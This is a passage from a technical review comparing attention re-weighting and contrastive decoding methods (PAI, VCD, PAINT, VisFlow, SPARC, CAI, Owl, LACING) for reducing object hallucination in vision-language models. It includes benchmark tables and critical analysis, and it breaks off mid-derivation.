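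PAI removes the image altogether and writes the weight as γ, which equals 1 + λ. According to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), an earlier method called M3ID also contrasted the model with a run without the image, and the general idea came from contrasting a strong language model with a weak one.

In an invented example for the blue banana, "blue" scores 2.0 and "yellow" 2.2 with the image, so the model wrongly answers "yellow". Without the image, they score 0 and 4. At PAI's setting of γ = 1.1, "blue" gets 1.1 × 2.0 − 0.1 × 0 = 2.20 and "yellow" gets 1.1 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.02, which corrects the answer. VCD's default of λ = 1, equivalent to γ = 2, would give "blue" 4.0 and "yellow" 0.4.

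The subtraction can also do harm, because predictions made without a clear image still reflect grammar and common sense. VCD therefore excludes any token whose probability with the original image is less than a tenth of the most probable token's. Zhu, Ji and colleagues found a related problem when they contrasted their image-biased model with the ordinary one. The correct token often gained the most from the added image attention when it was a content word, such as a noun or adjective, but often gained less than the wrong candidates when it was a function word, such as "the" or "to". They therefore weakened the contrast for function words. PAI uses the same γ for every token.

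On the MSCOCO part of POPE, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7% on the random split and from 79.0% to 80.9% on the adversarial split. On the adversarial split, recall rose by more than ten points while precision fell from 83.1% to 79.5%, because the model answered "yes" more often, including about absent objects. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) disputes that contrastive decoding methods such as VCD reduce hallucination.

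### What Liu and colleagues measured

Their main test used CHAIR on detailed descriptions of 500 MSCOCO photographs. They set α to 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.6 for Shikra and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4, and γ to 1.1 throughout. These results use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

| Model | CHAIR_S without PAI | CHAIR_S with PAI | CHAIR_I without PAI | CHAIR_I with PAI |
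|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.6 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 6.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.8 | 26.3 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Shikra | 51.2 | 37.6 | 14.4 | 10.0 |

For LLaVA-1.5, PAI nearly halved the share of captions with a hallucinated object. The 13-billion-parameter version improved less, from 44.0% to 33.0%. The gain was also smaller when the model sampled each token at random from the most probable candidates. LLaVA-1.5's share then fell from 58.2% to 43.4%, compared with 51.8% for VCD. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gain shrank because the candidates still included many hallucinated tokens.

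POPE scores improved much less. LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.8% when each question was asked separately, and from 85.7% to 87.5% when the questions formed one long conversation. Liu and colleagues expected this pattern because a one-word answer leaves little room for text inertia. For the same reason, single POPE questions barely test the problem PAI was designed to solve.

They also used MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 harder questions whose answers GPT-4 scores. PAI helped with questions about object attributes, absent objects and the image as a whole, but brought no noticeable improvement on comparisons or spatial relations. Each of the eight categories has only about a dozen questions, so the individual results are rough. Still, judging which of two objects is larger requires more than noticing both, and extra attention to every patch may not help the model compare them.

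Finally, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rated the models' descriptions of 50 photographs on a ten-point scale. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy score rose from 5.62 to 6.46, and its detail score stayed about the same. Shikra's accuracy score also rose, but its detail score fell slightly.

### A narrow range of useful settings

The ablation varies one setting at a time and shows how much the results depend on α. The table gives the scores for LLaVA-1.5 with γ at 1.1. Object F1 combines the share of objects in the photograph that a caption mentions with the share of objects in the caption that are actually in the photograph.

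| α | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 46.2 | 13.8 | 75.9 |
| 0.1 | 47.4 | 13.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.2 | 47.4 | 13.6 | 76.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 12.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 6.8 | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 62.6 |
| 0.7 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

The edit does nothing useful up to 0.2. Between 0.4 and 0.5, CHAIR_S falls by almost 18 points and F1 by about two. Judged by CHAIR alone, 0.6 is the best setting, but its captions leave out many objects that are in the photograph. At 0.7, the responses became so unbalanced that Liu and colleagues stopped the run.

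The useful range of α is different for the other models. At α = 0.5, MiniGPT-4 was already well past it, with a CHAIR_S of 5.4 and an F1 of 61.5, while Shikra's CHAIR_S had barely changed, from 56.2 unedited to 51.6. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the number of image tokens, which is 576 in LLaVA-1.5 and 32 in MiniGPT-4, and partly to how each model distributes its attention. The level of the logits could also contribute. Their settings for the main test match the best trade-offs in this ablation, which used the same captioning task, so the main results show PAI after tuning for that task.

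Extending the edit to the first layers affected Shikra and LLaVA-1.5 differently. Shikra's CHAIR_S went back to 56.4, erasing the whole benefit. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell further, to 20.6, but its F1 dropped to 71.7.

The contrastive stage seems to contribute little to the captioning result in LLaVA-1.5. With this stage active at α = 0.1, CHAIR_S was no better than in the unedited model. At α = 0.5, CHAIR_S stayed between 23.4 and 25.0 as γ rose from 1.1 to 2.0. MiniGPT-4 was far more sensitive to γ. The same change lowered its CHAIR_S from 21.2 to 8.4 and its F1 from 70.3 to 64.3.

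Liu and colleagues also compared PAI with adding a constant of 1.0 to every image logit, following Prompt Highlighter. This multiplies all the unnormalized image weights by 2.7 and keeps their proportions. The constant raised CHAIR_S for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 from 46.2 to 52.8, whereas PAI lowered it to 23.4. If a low image share were the whole problem, the constant should have lowered CHAIR_S too. PAI also redistributes attention among the image tokens, which may matter more than the total. But Liu and colleagues tried only one constant, and another might have done better.

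### Tests by other researchers

Two later papers tested PAI as a baseline for their own methods. Zhao and colleagues ran PAI's attention edit without its contrastive stage. In *AdaIAT*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the best settings for each method they compared. The models they tested included Janus-Pro, a newer open model that can also generate images.

| Test | Model | CHAIR_S before | CHAIR_S after | Object F1 before | Object F1 after |
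|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2 | 33.6 | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT | 34.2 | 34.0 | 72.2 | 73.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL | 39.2 | 36.0 | 75.0 | 71.9 |
| Zhong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0 | 31.8 | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Janus-Pro-7B | 25.8 | 20.4 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.6 | 32.0 | 76.5 | 74.7 |

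The large reduction in LLaVA-1.5 is clearly reproducible. The reduction is small in LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL, and Qwen2.5-VL loses some F1 in both tests. Zhao and colleagues also found that the edit raised the share of Qwen2.5-VL's captions with a hallucination from 25.9% to 34.7% on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images that includes captioning. Poor tuning could explain that result, but it is less likely to explain the small gain that Zhong and colleagues found after their search.

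On POPE, the edit alone lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by about one point on every split. Adding the contrastive stage raised accuracy to 0.1 to 0.8 points above the unedited model's. So the small POPE gain that Liu and colleagues reported may come more from the contrastive stage than from the extra attention.

Zhong and colleagues also noticed that the captions become more repetitive. Distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total, fell from 0.60 to 0.50 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Self-BLEU, which rises as generated texts overlap more, went from 0.06 to 0.24 on a second set of images. They attribute this to attention shifting from the text so far to the image, so that the model makes less use of what it has already written. One sample caption in the PAI paper twice describes a park bench in the middle of the scene with greenery behind it, in nearly the same words. Changes in repetition,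 like changes in caption length, can affect CHAIR even when the model recognizes objects no better or worse than before.

Their result that is hardest to reconcile with PAI's explanation came from applying the same formula to the text. They added α|x| to the logits of the words the model had already generated, in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and left the image logits unchanged. CHAIR_S fell from 49.0 to 29.8, slightly lower than with PAI, and the captions did not become more repetitive. If hallucination came from too much attention to the preceding text, this change should have increased it.

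Zhong and colleagues argue that the generated words already contain a summary of the relevant parts of the image. In support, they found that each generated word received about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much attention when the model named a real object as when it hallucinated one, while each image token received only 1 to 1.5 times as much. But these are averages per token, and hallucinations tend to come late in a caption, when more words share the attention, so some of the difference may be due to position. The edit's effect doesn't depend on that comparison, and it shows that CHAIR can fall a lot without more attention to the image.

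## Re-weighting chosen tokens, heads and layers

PAI boosts attention to every image token, in every head and almost every layer, at every step of the answer. Later methods target only certain image tokens, heads or steps, and some also change the attention to text. Most reuse PAI's formula or multiply attention weights, so they differ mainly in how they choose where and when to intervene.

### Choosing among image tokens

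Arif, Dip and colleagues (2025), in *PAINT*, choose tokens using the image encoder. Besides its patches, the encoder has a position called CLS, which collects information about the whole image. PAINT ranks the patches by how much attention CLS gives them. The top 25% in the encoder's first layer are "local" tokens, which tend to lie on details such as a bird's beak and feathers. The top 25% in layer 24 are "summary" tokens, background patches in which the encoder stores information about the image as a whole. In the language model, PAINT then changes each of their attention logits x:

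$$x\rightarrow\begin{cases}x+0.7\,|x| & \text{for local tokens}\\ x+0.4\,|x| & \text{for summary tokens.}\end{cases}$$

On 500 MSCOCO photographs, this lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 46.2 to 17.6, while PAI lowered it to 24.6. Object F1 fell from 75.9 to 71.8, and to 74.7 with PAI. The choice of tokens may explain only part of the difference, because PAI can also reach a lower CHAIR_S at a lower F1. Linear interpolation between PAI's results at α = 0.5 and α = 0.6 gives an F1 of about 70 at a CHAIR_S of 17.6, roughly two points below PAINT's.

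PAINT is also sensitive to its settings. Boosting the top 20% of tokens gave a CHAIR_S of 29.6 and an average caption length of 113, while boosting 30% gave 12.8 and 246. The longer captions were less likely to include hallucinated objects but had a lower F1, so they covered fewer of the objects in the picture and may have been repetitive. The tests also don't establish that the two kinds of token need different boosts, since the results for the first three settings of one boost are identical to those for the other. Because PAINT selects tokens in the encoder, before the model uses the question, it boosts the same patches whether a user asks about the banana or the plate.

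A second approach starts from attention sinks among the image tokens. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identifies these sinks by exceptionally large values in certain entries of their vectors. Its method, VAR, moves surplus attention from the start token and the image sinks to other image tokens. This can raise the total attention to the image, but much of the change is a shift from some image tokens to others.

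Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, disagree about what image sinks do. They suggest that sinks gather information about the whole image, so a model may need them. Their method, VisFlow, scores each image token j by the attention it receives from the other image tokens:

$$R(j)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i\in V,\;i\neq j}A^{(h)}(i,j),$$

where V is the set of image positions and H is the number of heads. A token that scores more than a twentieth of the highest score counts as salient, and one that scores more than half of it counts as a sink. VisFlow multiplies the attention from text to salient tokens by k and to sinks by δ, then rescales the row to sum to 1. It ranks tokens by attention within the image because attention from text favors the image tokens closest to it in the sequence, whatever they show.

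For captions, Tang and colleagues set k to 10 and δ to 0.4, which weakens the sinks. For POPE they set both to 20, which boosts sinks as much as salient tokens, although they define VisFlow with δ below 1. On POPE's adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5's F1 was 73.5 unedited, 73.6 with VAR and 84.4 with VisFlow. These results don't settle the dispute about sinks, because VisFlow also changes heads and applies a very large boost.

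The prompt may also have inflated VisFlow's gain. Tang and colleagues told the model to "find evidence first" and then answer. With this prompt but without VisFlow, LLaVA-1.5 scored more than ten points below the 84.2 its developers had reported for that split, so VisFlow did little more than restore the published score.

### Choosing heads

The second part of VisFlow reduces attention to text in particular heads. A head is system-dominated if its attention to the system prompt exceeds 0.8, and text-dominated if its attention to the question and answer exceeds 0.3. Many text-dominated heads attend mainly to the word just before the current one. For LLaVA-1.5, VisFlow cuts attention to the system prompt by 60% in system-dominated heads in all layers. In text-dominated heads, it removes attention to the question and answer, but only in the first eight layers.

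Tang and colleagues tested what each type of head does by switching off its four strongest heads while LLaVA-1.5 wrote captions of up to 64 tokens. Recall is the share of photographed objects that the captions mention.

| Heads switched off | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 6.8 | 59.1 |
| Image-attending | 46.0 | 22.1 | 56.4 |
| System-dominated | 20.0 | 6.7 | 58.0 |
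| Text-dominated | 19.0 | 7.2 | 58.4 |
| Text-dominated, early layers only | 15.0 | 5.7 | 57.4 |
| Random | 20.0 | 7.4 | 56.0 |

Four image-attending heads out of 1,024 clearly matter a great deal, which fits the earlier warning that averaging over heads can hide the important ones. This doesn't show that those four heads attend too little to the image in the unedited model. The system-dominated heads seem dispensable.

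With both parts of VisFlow active, CHAIR_S was 15.0 and recall was 63.1. Without the change to system-dominated heads, CHAIR_S fell further to 12.0, but recall also fell to 60.1. MiniGPT-4 compresses the image into 32 tokens, so Tang and colleagues applied only the part of VisFlow that changes heads. Its CHAIR_S fell from 25.0 to 18.0 and its recall from 58.7 to 57.3.

### Following a caption as it grows

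Uniform boosting can make captions more accurate by making them less complete. In *Visual Attention Never Fades*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately and completely LLaVA-1.5's captions named objects, and proposed SPARC as a remedy.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| VCD | 83.2 | 77.5 | 80.3 |
| PAI | 90.6 | 72.4 | 80.5 |
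| SPARC | 87.7 | 80.0 | 83.7 |

To find out why recall fell, they generated 3,000 captions and compared the model's attention maps over the image at the first 100 tokens of each. A uniform boost made the maps vary much less from word to word and increased the attention on image sinks relative to other image tokens. A model that keeps attending to the same patches may be less likely to mention the rest of the picture, though the experiment shows only that the two effects occur together.

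SPARC selects tokens whose attention has suddenly increased. If a(t, j) is the attention to image token j at step t, averaged over the heads of one middle or late layer, the score is

$$r_{t,j}=\frac{a_{t,j}-\tilde a_{t-1,j}}{\tilde a_{t-1,j}},\qquad \tilde a_{t-1,j}=0.1\,\tilde a_{t-2,j}+0.9\,a_{t-1,j}.$$

The moving average ã gives 90% of its weight to the latest step, so in practice the score compares the current word with the previous one. The threshold for LLaVA-1.5 is 1.5. A patch whose attention rises from 0.001 to 0.003 scores 2 and qualifies, while a sink that stays at 0.05 scores 0. Each selection permanently multiplies the token's contribution by 1.1 in all layers, even if the caption later describes another object. Ten selections multiply it by 2.6.

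SPARC applies this factor to the token's stored value vector. This leaves the attention weights of all other tokens unchanged, whereas changing the logits would not. The difference matters for interpreting why image boosting works.

Jung and colleagues also tested newer models with CLAIR, in which GPT-4o judges whether a caption and a detailed reference caption describe the same image. On one set of 400 images, SPARC raised the score from 56.4 to 61.5 for LLaVA-1.5, from 58.9 to 64.9 for LLaVA-NeXT and from 78.3 to 79.7 for Qwen2-VL. Each model needed its own selection threshold. In a human comparison of 100 LLaVA-1.5 captions, SPARC beat the unedited model on both precision and recall. It beat uniform boosting on recall but did slightly worse on precision.

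### Acting only on uncertain words

SPARC still intervenes throughout the caption. Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*, try to leave most words alone. Their method, CAI, compares the current text token with each image token at the entrance to the language model. If c is the cosine similarity of their vectors, the edit is

$$x\rightarrow x+w\,|x|,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c}}.$$

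This is PAI's formula with a separate strength for each patch. Since the similarity c lies between −1 and 1, the strength w lies between 0.27 and 0.73. An unrelated patch with a similarity of 0 gets a strength of 0.5, the value PAI uses for LLaVA-1.5. CAI therefore boosts every image token and only moderately favors the relevant ones.

CAI is stricter, at least in principle, about when it intervenes. It acts only in late layers, from about layer 27 of 32, and only when the model is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, it turns the vector from the preceding layer into a provisional prediction of the next token and computes the entropy of that prediction. The best threshold tested was 0.1. With natural logarithms, a prediction that gives one token 98% and another 2% has an entropy close to that, so even slight uncertainty can trigger the edit. CAI also misses confident errors. In one example,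 the model wrote "plane" for a picture without one, and the entropy stayed below the threshold in multiple layers.

Lei and colleagues separated the attention edit from contrastive decoding, which is optional in their method. All results are for LLaVA-1.5. The POPE figures are average accuracies on images from A-OKVQA, a visual question-answering dataset.

| Method | POPE accuracy | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|
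| Unedited | 74.8 | 56.6 |
| PAI, attention only | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| CAI, attention only | 77.1 | 43.6 |
| PAI with contrastive decoding | 75.8 | 54.0 |
| CAI with contrastive decoding | 83.7 | 39.6 |

The attention edit accounts for most of CAI's improvement on captions, but only 2.3 points of its 8.9-point improvement on POPE. The comparison of the full methods is also uneven, because CAI's search favored a contrastive coefficient of 3.0, while PAI ran with its default of 1.1.

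PAI's caption result is also unusually poor. In *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, Jo, Bae and Kim (2026) started from nearly the same unedited CHAIR_S, 56.2, with the same 128-token limit, and PAI lowered it to 25.6, which is better than CAI's own result. They used greedy decoding, and PAI works better with greedy decoding than with sampling, but the gap is large enough to make rankings across these papers unreliable.

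Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that their edit changes attention as little as possible for a given gain in relevance. The proof concerns new weights proportional to

$$a_i\,e^{\lambda s_i},$$

where a is the original weight, s is the similarity and λ sets the strength. Among all distributions equally close to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, this one has the highest average similarity. But CAI's actual boost is w|x|, which also depends on the attention logit. A patch with a large logit can gain more than a more relevant patch with a small one, so the proof doesn't cover the method as Lei and colleagues ran it.

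*SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) adjusts image attention at punctuation and words such as "and", which it treats as attention sinks within the caption. Shukla and Kira found that 88.4% of hallucination errors came within five tokens after one of these sinks. At each sink, SAGE compares where the model attends with the image regions that most affect its prediction of the preceding nouns and adjectives. It strengthens image attention if the overlap is high enough and weakens it otherwise. The 88.4% is hard to interpret without the same figure for correctly named objects, since many of those would also fall within five tokens of a comma, a period or an "and" in an ordinary caption.

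### Comparing image and text attention

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, adjust both modalities. They found that raising image attention reduced hallucination but shortened the output, while raising attention to the question and the preceding answer did the opposite. Their method, Owl, monitors the ratio

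$$\text{VTACR}=\frac{A_V/|V|}{A_T/|T|},$$

where A_V and A_T are the total attention to the image and to this text, and |V| and |T| are the numbers of tokens. Apart from small differences in which tokens count, this is the modality dominance index turned upside down, so it too depends on token counts and rises as a caption grows, even if the attention shares stay fixed.

Owl takes 2,000 hallucinated samples and finds the 80th percentile of the ratio in each layer. When the current ratio is below that threshold, Owl adjusts the strength of its edit. The adjustment therefore applies to about 80% of tokens like those in the hallucinated samples, but to be useful, it must apply less often to correct tokens. According to the paper's text, the adjustment strengthens the edit, but the printed formula would weaken it. The formula subtracts the threshold from the current ratio and adds a multiple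 of the result, which is negative whenever the adjustment applies.

Owl then runs the model in two ways. The image-favoring run changes image logits to x + α|x| and text logits to x − β|x|. The text-favoring run reverses the signs. The final scores are

$$(1+\lambda)\log p_{\text{image-favoring}}-\lambda\log p_{\text{text-favoring}},\qquad \lambda=0.2.$$

Unlike VCD and PAI, Owl keeps the image intact in both runs and makes the second one rely on it less.

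Owl lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 47.4 to 26.2, while PAI lowered it to 31.8. Captions averaged 98 tokens with Owl, 85 with PAI and 109 with the unedited model. Shikra's CHAIR_S was 51.9 unedited, 29.3 with Owl and 37.6 with PAI. These are the best of 20 runs, so typical results would be worse. On adversarial POPE, LLaVA-1.5 scored 90.5 with Owl and 90.3 with PAI, a negligible difference. Owl's effect on general visual question answering was mixed. LLaVA-1.5 gained 3.7 points on VizWiz, which contains photographs taken by blind people, and lost 1.8 on VQAv2, a large general dataset.

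### Moving attention away from the system prompt

All of these methods except VisFlow's head edit focus on the image or on the question and answer. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues examine everything that comes before the image, which is the start token and the system message. They call this the system part of the input, and earlier work found that it often receives over 70% of all attention.

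Their main intervention removes all attention to the system part and gives it to the image and the question in proportion to what each already has. If the system share is s and another part's share is r, that part's new share is

$$r'=r+s\cdot\frac{r}{1-s}=\frac{r}{1-s}.$$

Suppose the system part has 70% of the attention, the image 5% and the question 25%. The intervention changes these shares to 0%, 16.7% and 83.3%. The image and the question each get 3.3 times as much attention, so the ratio between them stays at one to five. Unlike PAI, the intervention does not shift the balance from text to image.

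Chan and colleagues applied it to the last eight of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers and measured the yes-bias, the tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question. Their six benchmarks use pairs of matched questions, one with the correct answer "yes" and the other "no". In Winoground, for example, the two captions contain the same words in a different order. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. All figures in the table are percentages, and "after" means with the system intervention applied.

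| Benchmark | "Yes" is correct | "Yes" answers, before | "Yes" answers, after | Paired accuracy, before | Paired accuracy, PAI | Paired accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 42.2 | 89.8 | 59.6 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 19.1 |
| Winoground | 50.0 | 95.4 | 75.4 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 19.5 |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 25.9 |
| NaturalBench | 50.0 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 21.6 | 21.1 | 34.6 |
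| BEAF | 34.1 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| MME | 50.0 | 42.3 | 29.0 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 21.5 |

The intervention reduced "yes" answers on all six benchmarks and raised paired accuracy on five. PAI had almost no effect. Doubling image attention in selected heads helped somewhat, raising paired accuracy on NaturalBench to 23.7%, still far below 34.6%.

Saying "no" more often, even at random, would produce some of the improvement in paired accuracy. Guessing "yes" 75.4% of the time would get 18.6% of Winoground's pairs right, close to the model's 19.5%. The same calculation gives 12.2% for SugarCrepe and 22.2% for NaturalBench, where the model did much better than guessing. Accuracy on single questions is more informative, because guessing yields 50% on these three benchmarks however often the guess is "yes". Single-question accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.9% on Winoground, from 57.5% to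 62.8% on SugarCrepe and from 60.2% to 66.0% on NaturalBench.

These gains are real, but they don't necessarily mean that the model gets more information from the image. If the original model answers "yes" too often, a stricter threshold for "yes" would correct some of its least confident answers without any new visual information. The comparison didn't include a method that only changes this threshold.

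Two other tests are consistent with this interpretation. On NaturalBench questions with the answers A and B, the intervention raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. Chan and colleagues also showed the model a pizza topped with strawberries and asked whether the scene was normal. The intervention changed the answer from "yes" to "no", but the explanations for both answers described the topping as unusual.

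They explain the failure on MME differently, suggesting that late attention to the system part helps the model combine the input into a coarse summary. Such a summary is enough for MME, where many questions ask about the general kind of scene or artwork, but not for telling two similar captions apart. In support, the similarity between image and text vectors in the affected layers fell after the intervention. However, the unedited model already answered "yes" too rarely on MME, so pushing it further toward "no" would lower its score anyway. On POPE, the intervention raised accuracy on the adversarial split, where the model answered "yes" too often, and lowered it on the other two. The two explanations predict the same result in each of these cases.

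The method of Jo and colleagues contrasts attention outputs with and without the image inside each layer. It can lower the rate of "yes" answers in one model and raise it in another. Their adversarial POPE results imply that LLaVA-1.5's rate fell from about 60% to 47%, and its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.2%. Qwen-VL's rate rose from about 40% to 50%, and its accuracy fell slightly.

The system intervention also transfers unevenly to other models. LLaVA-NeXT 7B improved on five benchmarks, but its MME accuracy fell from 75.7% to 40.6%. The larger LLaVA-1.5 13B gained at most 0.6 points on any benchmark and got worse on some. In Qwen2-VL, no score rose by more than 0.3 points. Chan and colleagues take the Qwen2-VL results as support for their account because moving attention from the question to the image did more harm, but the effects of their own intervention are too small to support it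 much.

### Is a lack of image attention the cause?

Chan and colleagues object to the reasoning behind image boosting in general. They argue that its proponents assume the image gets too little attention, raise that attention, and treat any fall in hallucination as confirmation, without measuring the supposed deficit or showing that attention to other parts of the input matters less.

The objection is stronger because boosting attention to the image also reduces attention to other tokens, especially to a large sink such as the start token. If hallucination then falls, the cause could be the extra attention to the image, or the reduced attention to the start token or the text.

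To separate these possibilities, Chan and colleagues moved attention between one pair of input parts at a time, again in the last eight layers. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on single questions.

| Attention moved | SugarCrepe | NaturalBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 60.2 |
| From question to image | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| From system part to image | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| From system part to question | 65.0 | 67.5 |

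The last transfer worked best, which suggests that the image was not the only part receiving too little attention. It may have worked best because the question's tokens already contain much of the image information by these layers, as Wu, Zhang and Zhou found in the same model. In LLaVA-NeXT and the larger LLaVA-1.5, the two transfers from the system part worked about equally well.

The other experiments partly answer this. When Chan and colleagues deleted the system attention without giving it to anything else, the results hardly changed, so the image or the question has to gain some attention. SPARC strengthens selected image tokens without lowering any other token's weight, and still raises precision and recall. But the image's relative influence grows, so even this result can't show that the image started with too little.

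The tasks differ as well. Chan and colleagues studied one-word answers and say that their account needs testing on longer ones. Yu and colleagues found that raising attention to the question and the preceding answer increased hallucination in captions, but Zhong and colleagues reduced hallucination by raising attention to the preceding answer alone, in the middle layers. "Text attention" covers tokens with quite different roles, so anyone who claims that it causes hallucination has to specify which tokens they mean.

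### Agreement and disagreement about layers and heads

These methods all assume that the trained model already has the information it needs but distributes its attention badly. None of them changes the encoder or the model's learned weights. They also depend on tuning. PAINT's token share, SPARC's threshold and Owl's strengths all come from model-specific searches or choices, and VisFlow uses different settings for POPE and captions.

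They agree much less about where to intervene. VisFlow edits text-dominated heads only in the first eight layers of LLaVA-1.5, where switching off such heads reduced hallucination. CAI intervenes only in roughly the last six layers, because Lei and colleagues believe the model loses visual grounding there. SPARC reads attention from layer 20 and applies its boost in every layer. Chan and colleagues found that moving attention in the first half of the model consistently hurt performance on their benchmarks, and that moving more than 30% of it across the whole model tended to make the model stop working.

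In the last eight layers, removing all attention to the image left LLaVA-1.5's SugarCrepe accuracy almost unchanged, so the model doesn't seem to need image attention there. But moving attention from the system part to the image in the same layers raised accuracy by several points. Chan and colleagues did not expect this and suggest that the image may have a more subtle deficit. Another possibility is that any strong intervention in the late layers makes the model less likely to answer "yes".

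The results on system-dominated heads are easier to reconcile. Tang and colleagues saw no effect on hallucination when they switched such heads off, and Chan and colleagues saw little effect when they deleted the system attention. Both removed attention without redistributing it to other tokens. If the start token contributes almost nothing to a head's output, as in the worked example with the blue banana, deleting its weight should change little, but moving that weight to tokens with content should change a lot.

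For newer models, the choice of layers and heads may matter less than these disagreements suggest. SPARC raised Qwen2-VL's caption score by 1.4 points and LLaVA-1.5's by 5.1, and the system intervention had almost no effect on Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's developers trained the image encoder and the language model together, which Chan and colleagues speculate leads to better-distributed attention even without intervention.

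## Giving images and text separate attention

In *Looking Beyond Text*, Zhao, Si and colleagues (2024) change the attention formula and train the model with the new version, rather than re-weighting attention in a finished model. Their method, LACING, appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 and has two parts. Multimodal dual attention applies separate softmaxes to image tokens and text tokens, so they no longer compete for weight. Soft-image guidance is a form of contrastive decoding in which a learned placeholder stands in for the image.

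### Two softmaxes in place of one

Dual attention computes one softmax over the image tokens and another over the text tokens, adds the two sets of weights, and multiplies the result by the values. Here is the invented row from the PAI example again.

| Tokens | Logit of each | Ordinary attention | Dual attention | Dual attention, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 4 | 62.3% | 71.1% | 35.6% |
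| Three text tokens | 2 | 25.3% | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Four image tokens | 1 | 12.4% | 100% | 50% |
| Total | | 100% | 200% | 100% |

The image's share of attention rises from 12.4% to 50%, and it would be 50% whatever the starting share. If all four image logits were −2 instead of 1, the image's share under ordinary attention would be 0.7%, but the dual-attention columns would stay the same.

To see what the change removes, let s be the image attention share in ordinary attention. Let o_V be the average of the image values under the image softmax, and o_T the same average for the text. The two outputs are then

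$$o_{\text{ordinary}}=s\,o_V+(1-s)\,o_T,\qquad o_{\text{dual}}=o_V+o_T.$$

In ordinary attention, s varies from head to head and from word to word, so a head can raise it at the name of an object and lower it at "the". Dual attention prevents this. A model can still learn to ignore the image by putting most of the image softmax on one token whose value vector is close to zero. Its image attention share would be 50%, but the image would contribute almost nothing.

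The share is therefore fixed by design and isn't evidence that dual attention has reduced text bias. Zhao and colleagues compare attention maps for LLaVA-1.5 and their own model, but any even split between image and text in their model's maps follows from the formula.

Their appendix gives a related example, Chameleon, which was trained from scratch on a balanced mix of image and text tokens. It spreads attention fairly evenly between the two in all layers, but it scored 56.1% on science questions that don't need the image and only 37.3% on questions that do. Zhao and colleagues count this gap as substantial language bias. The measure is crude, because one set of questions may be harder. LLaVA's scores, as printed, differ in the opposite direction (56.8% and 72.8%).

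The masks printed in the paper need two corrections. First, they multiply the logits of excluded positions by 0, but a logit of 0 still gets weight because e^0 = 1. In the example row, 27% of the "image" softmax would go to text tokens. Excluded logits should be set to minus infinity. Second, the text mask lets position i attend to position j when i ≤ j, which means itself and later tokens, but a causal mask requires j ≤ i. A model that followed the printed version couldn't use its own earlier words, so the mistakes are presumably in the notation and not in the code.

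The weights in each row also sum to 2, and the formula does not rescale them. Halving them would keep the even split. Without halving, the larger weights change the size of the output, which affects a model trained with weights that sum to 1. This is one reason to retrain with dual attention instead of switching it on in a finished model.

Dual attention also lets image tokens attend to each other in both directions, but most of the gain does not depend on this change. On LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 scored 64.4, the retrained model with ordinary one-way attention among image tokens scored 69.6, and the full version scored 70.3. LLaVA-Bench has 60 open-ended questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers against reference answers.

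### A learned placeholder for the image

PAI deletes the image for its contrastive run, while VCD adds noise to it. Zhao and colleagues object that the model was never trained on such inputs. Deleting the image removes most of the input sequence, and noise may introduce content that was not in the image.

Soft-image guidance trains the model to answer without an image by using a placeholder made of 576 learned vectors, the same number as LLaVA-1.5's image tokens. The placeholder replaces the image in each training example with 10% probability, and its vectors are trained together with the rest of the model. When the image is replaced, the model can learn only which answers the text makes likely, so its output with the placeholder becomes a trained estimate of the answer from text alone.

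The decoding rule comes from Bayes' theorem. For a candidate token y and an image v,

$$\log p(y\mid v)=\log p(v\mid y)+\log p(y)-\log p(v).$$

The first term on the right measures how well the image fits the candidate. Multiplying that term by λ and dropping log p(v), which is the same for every candidate, gives

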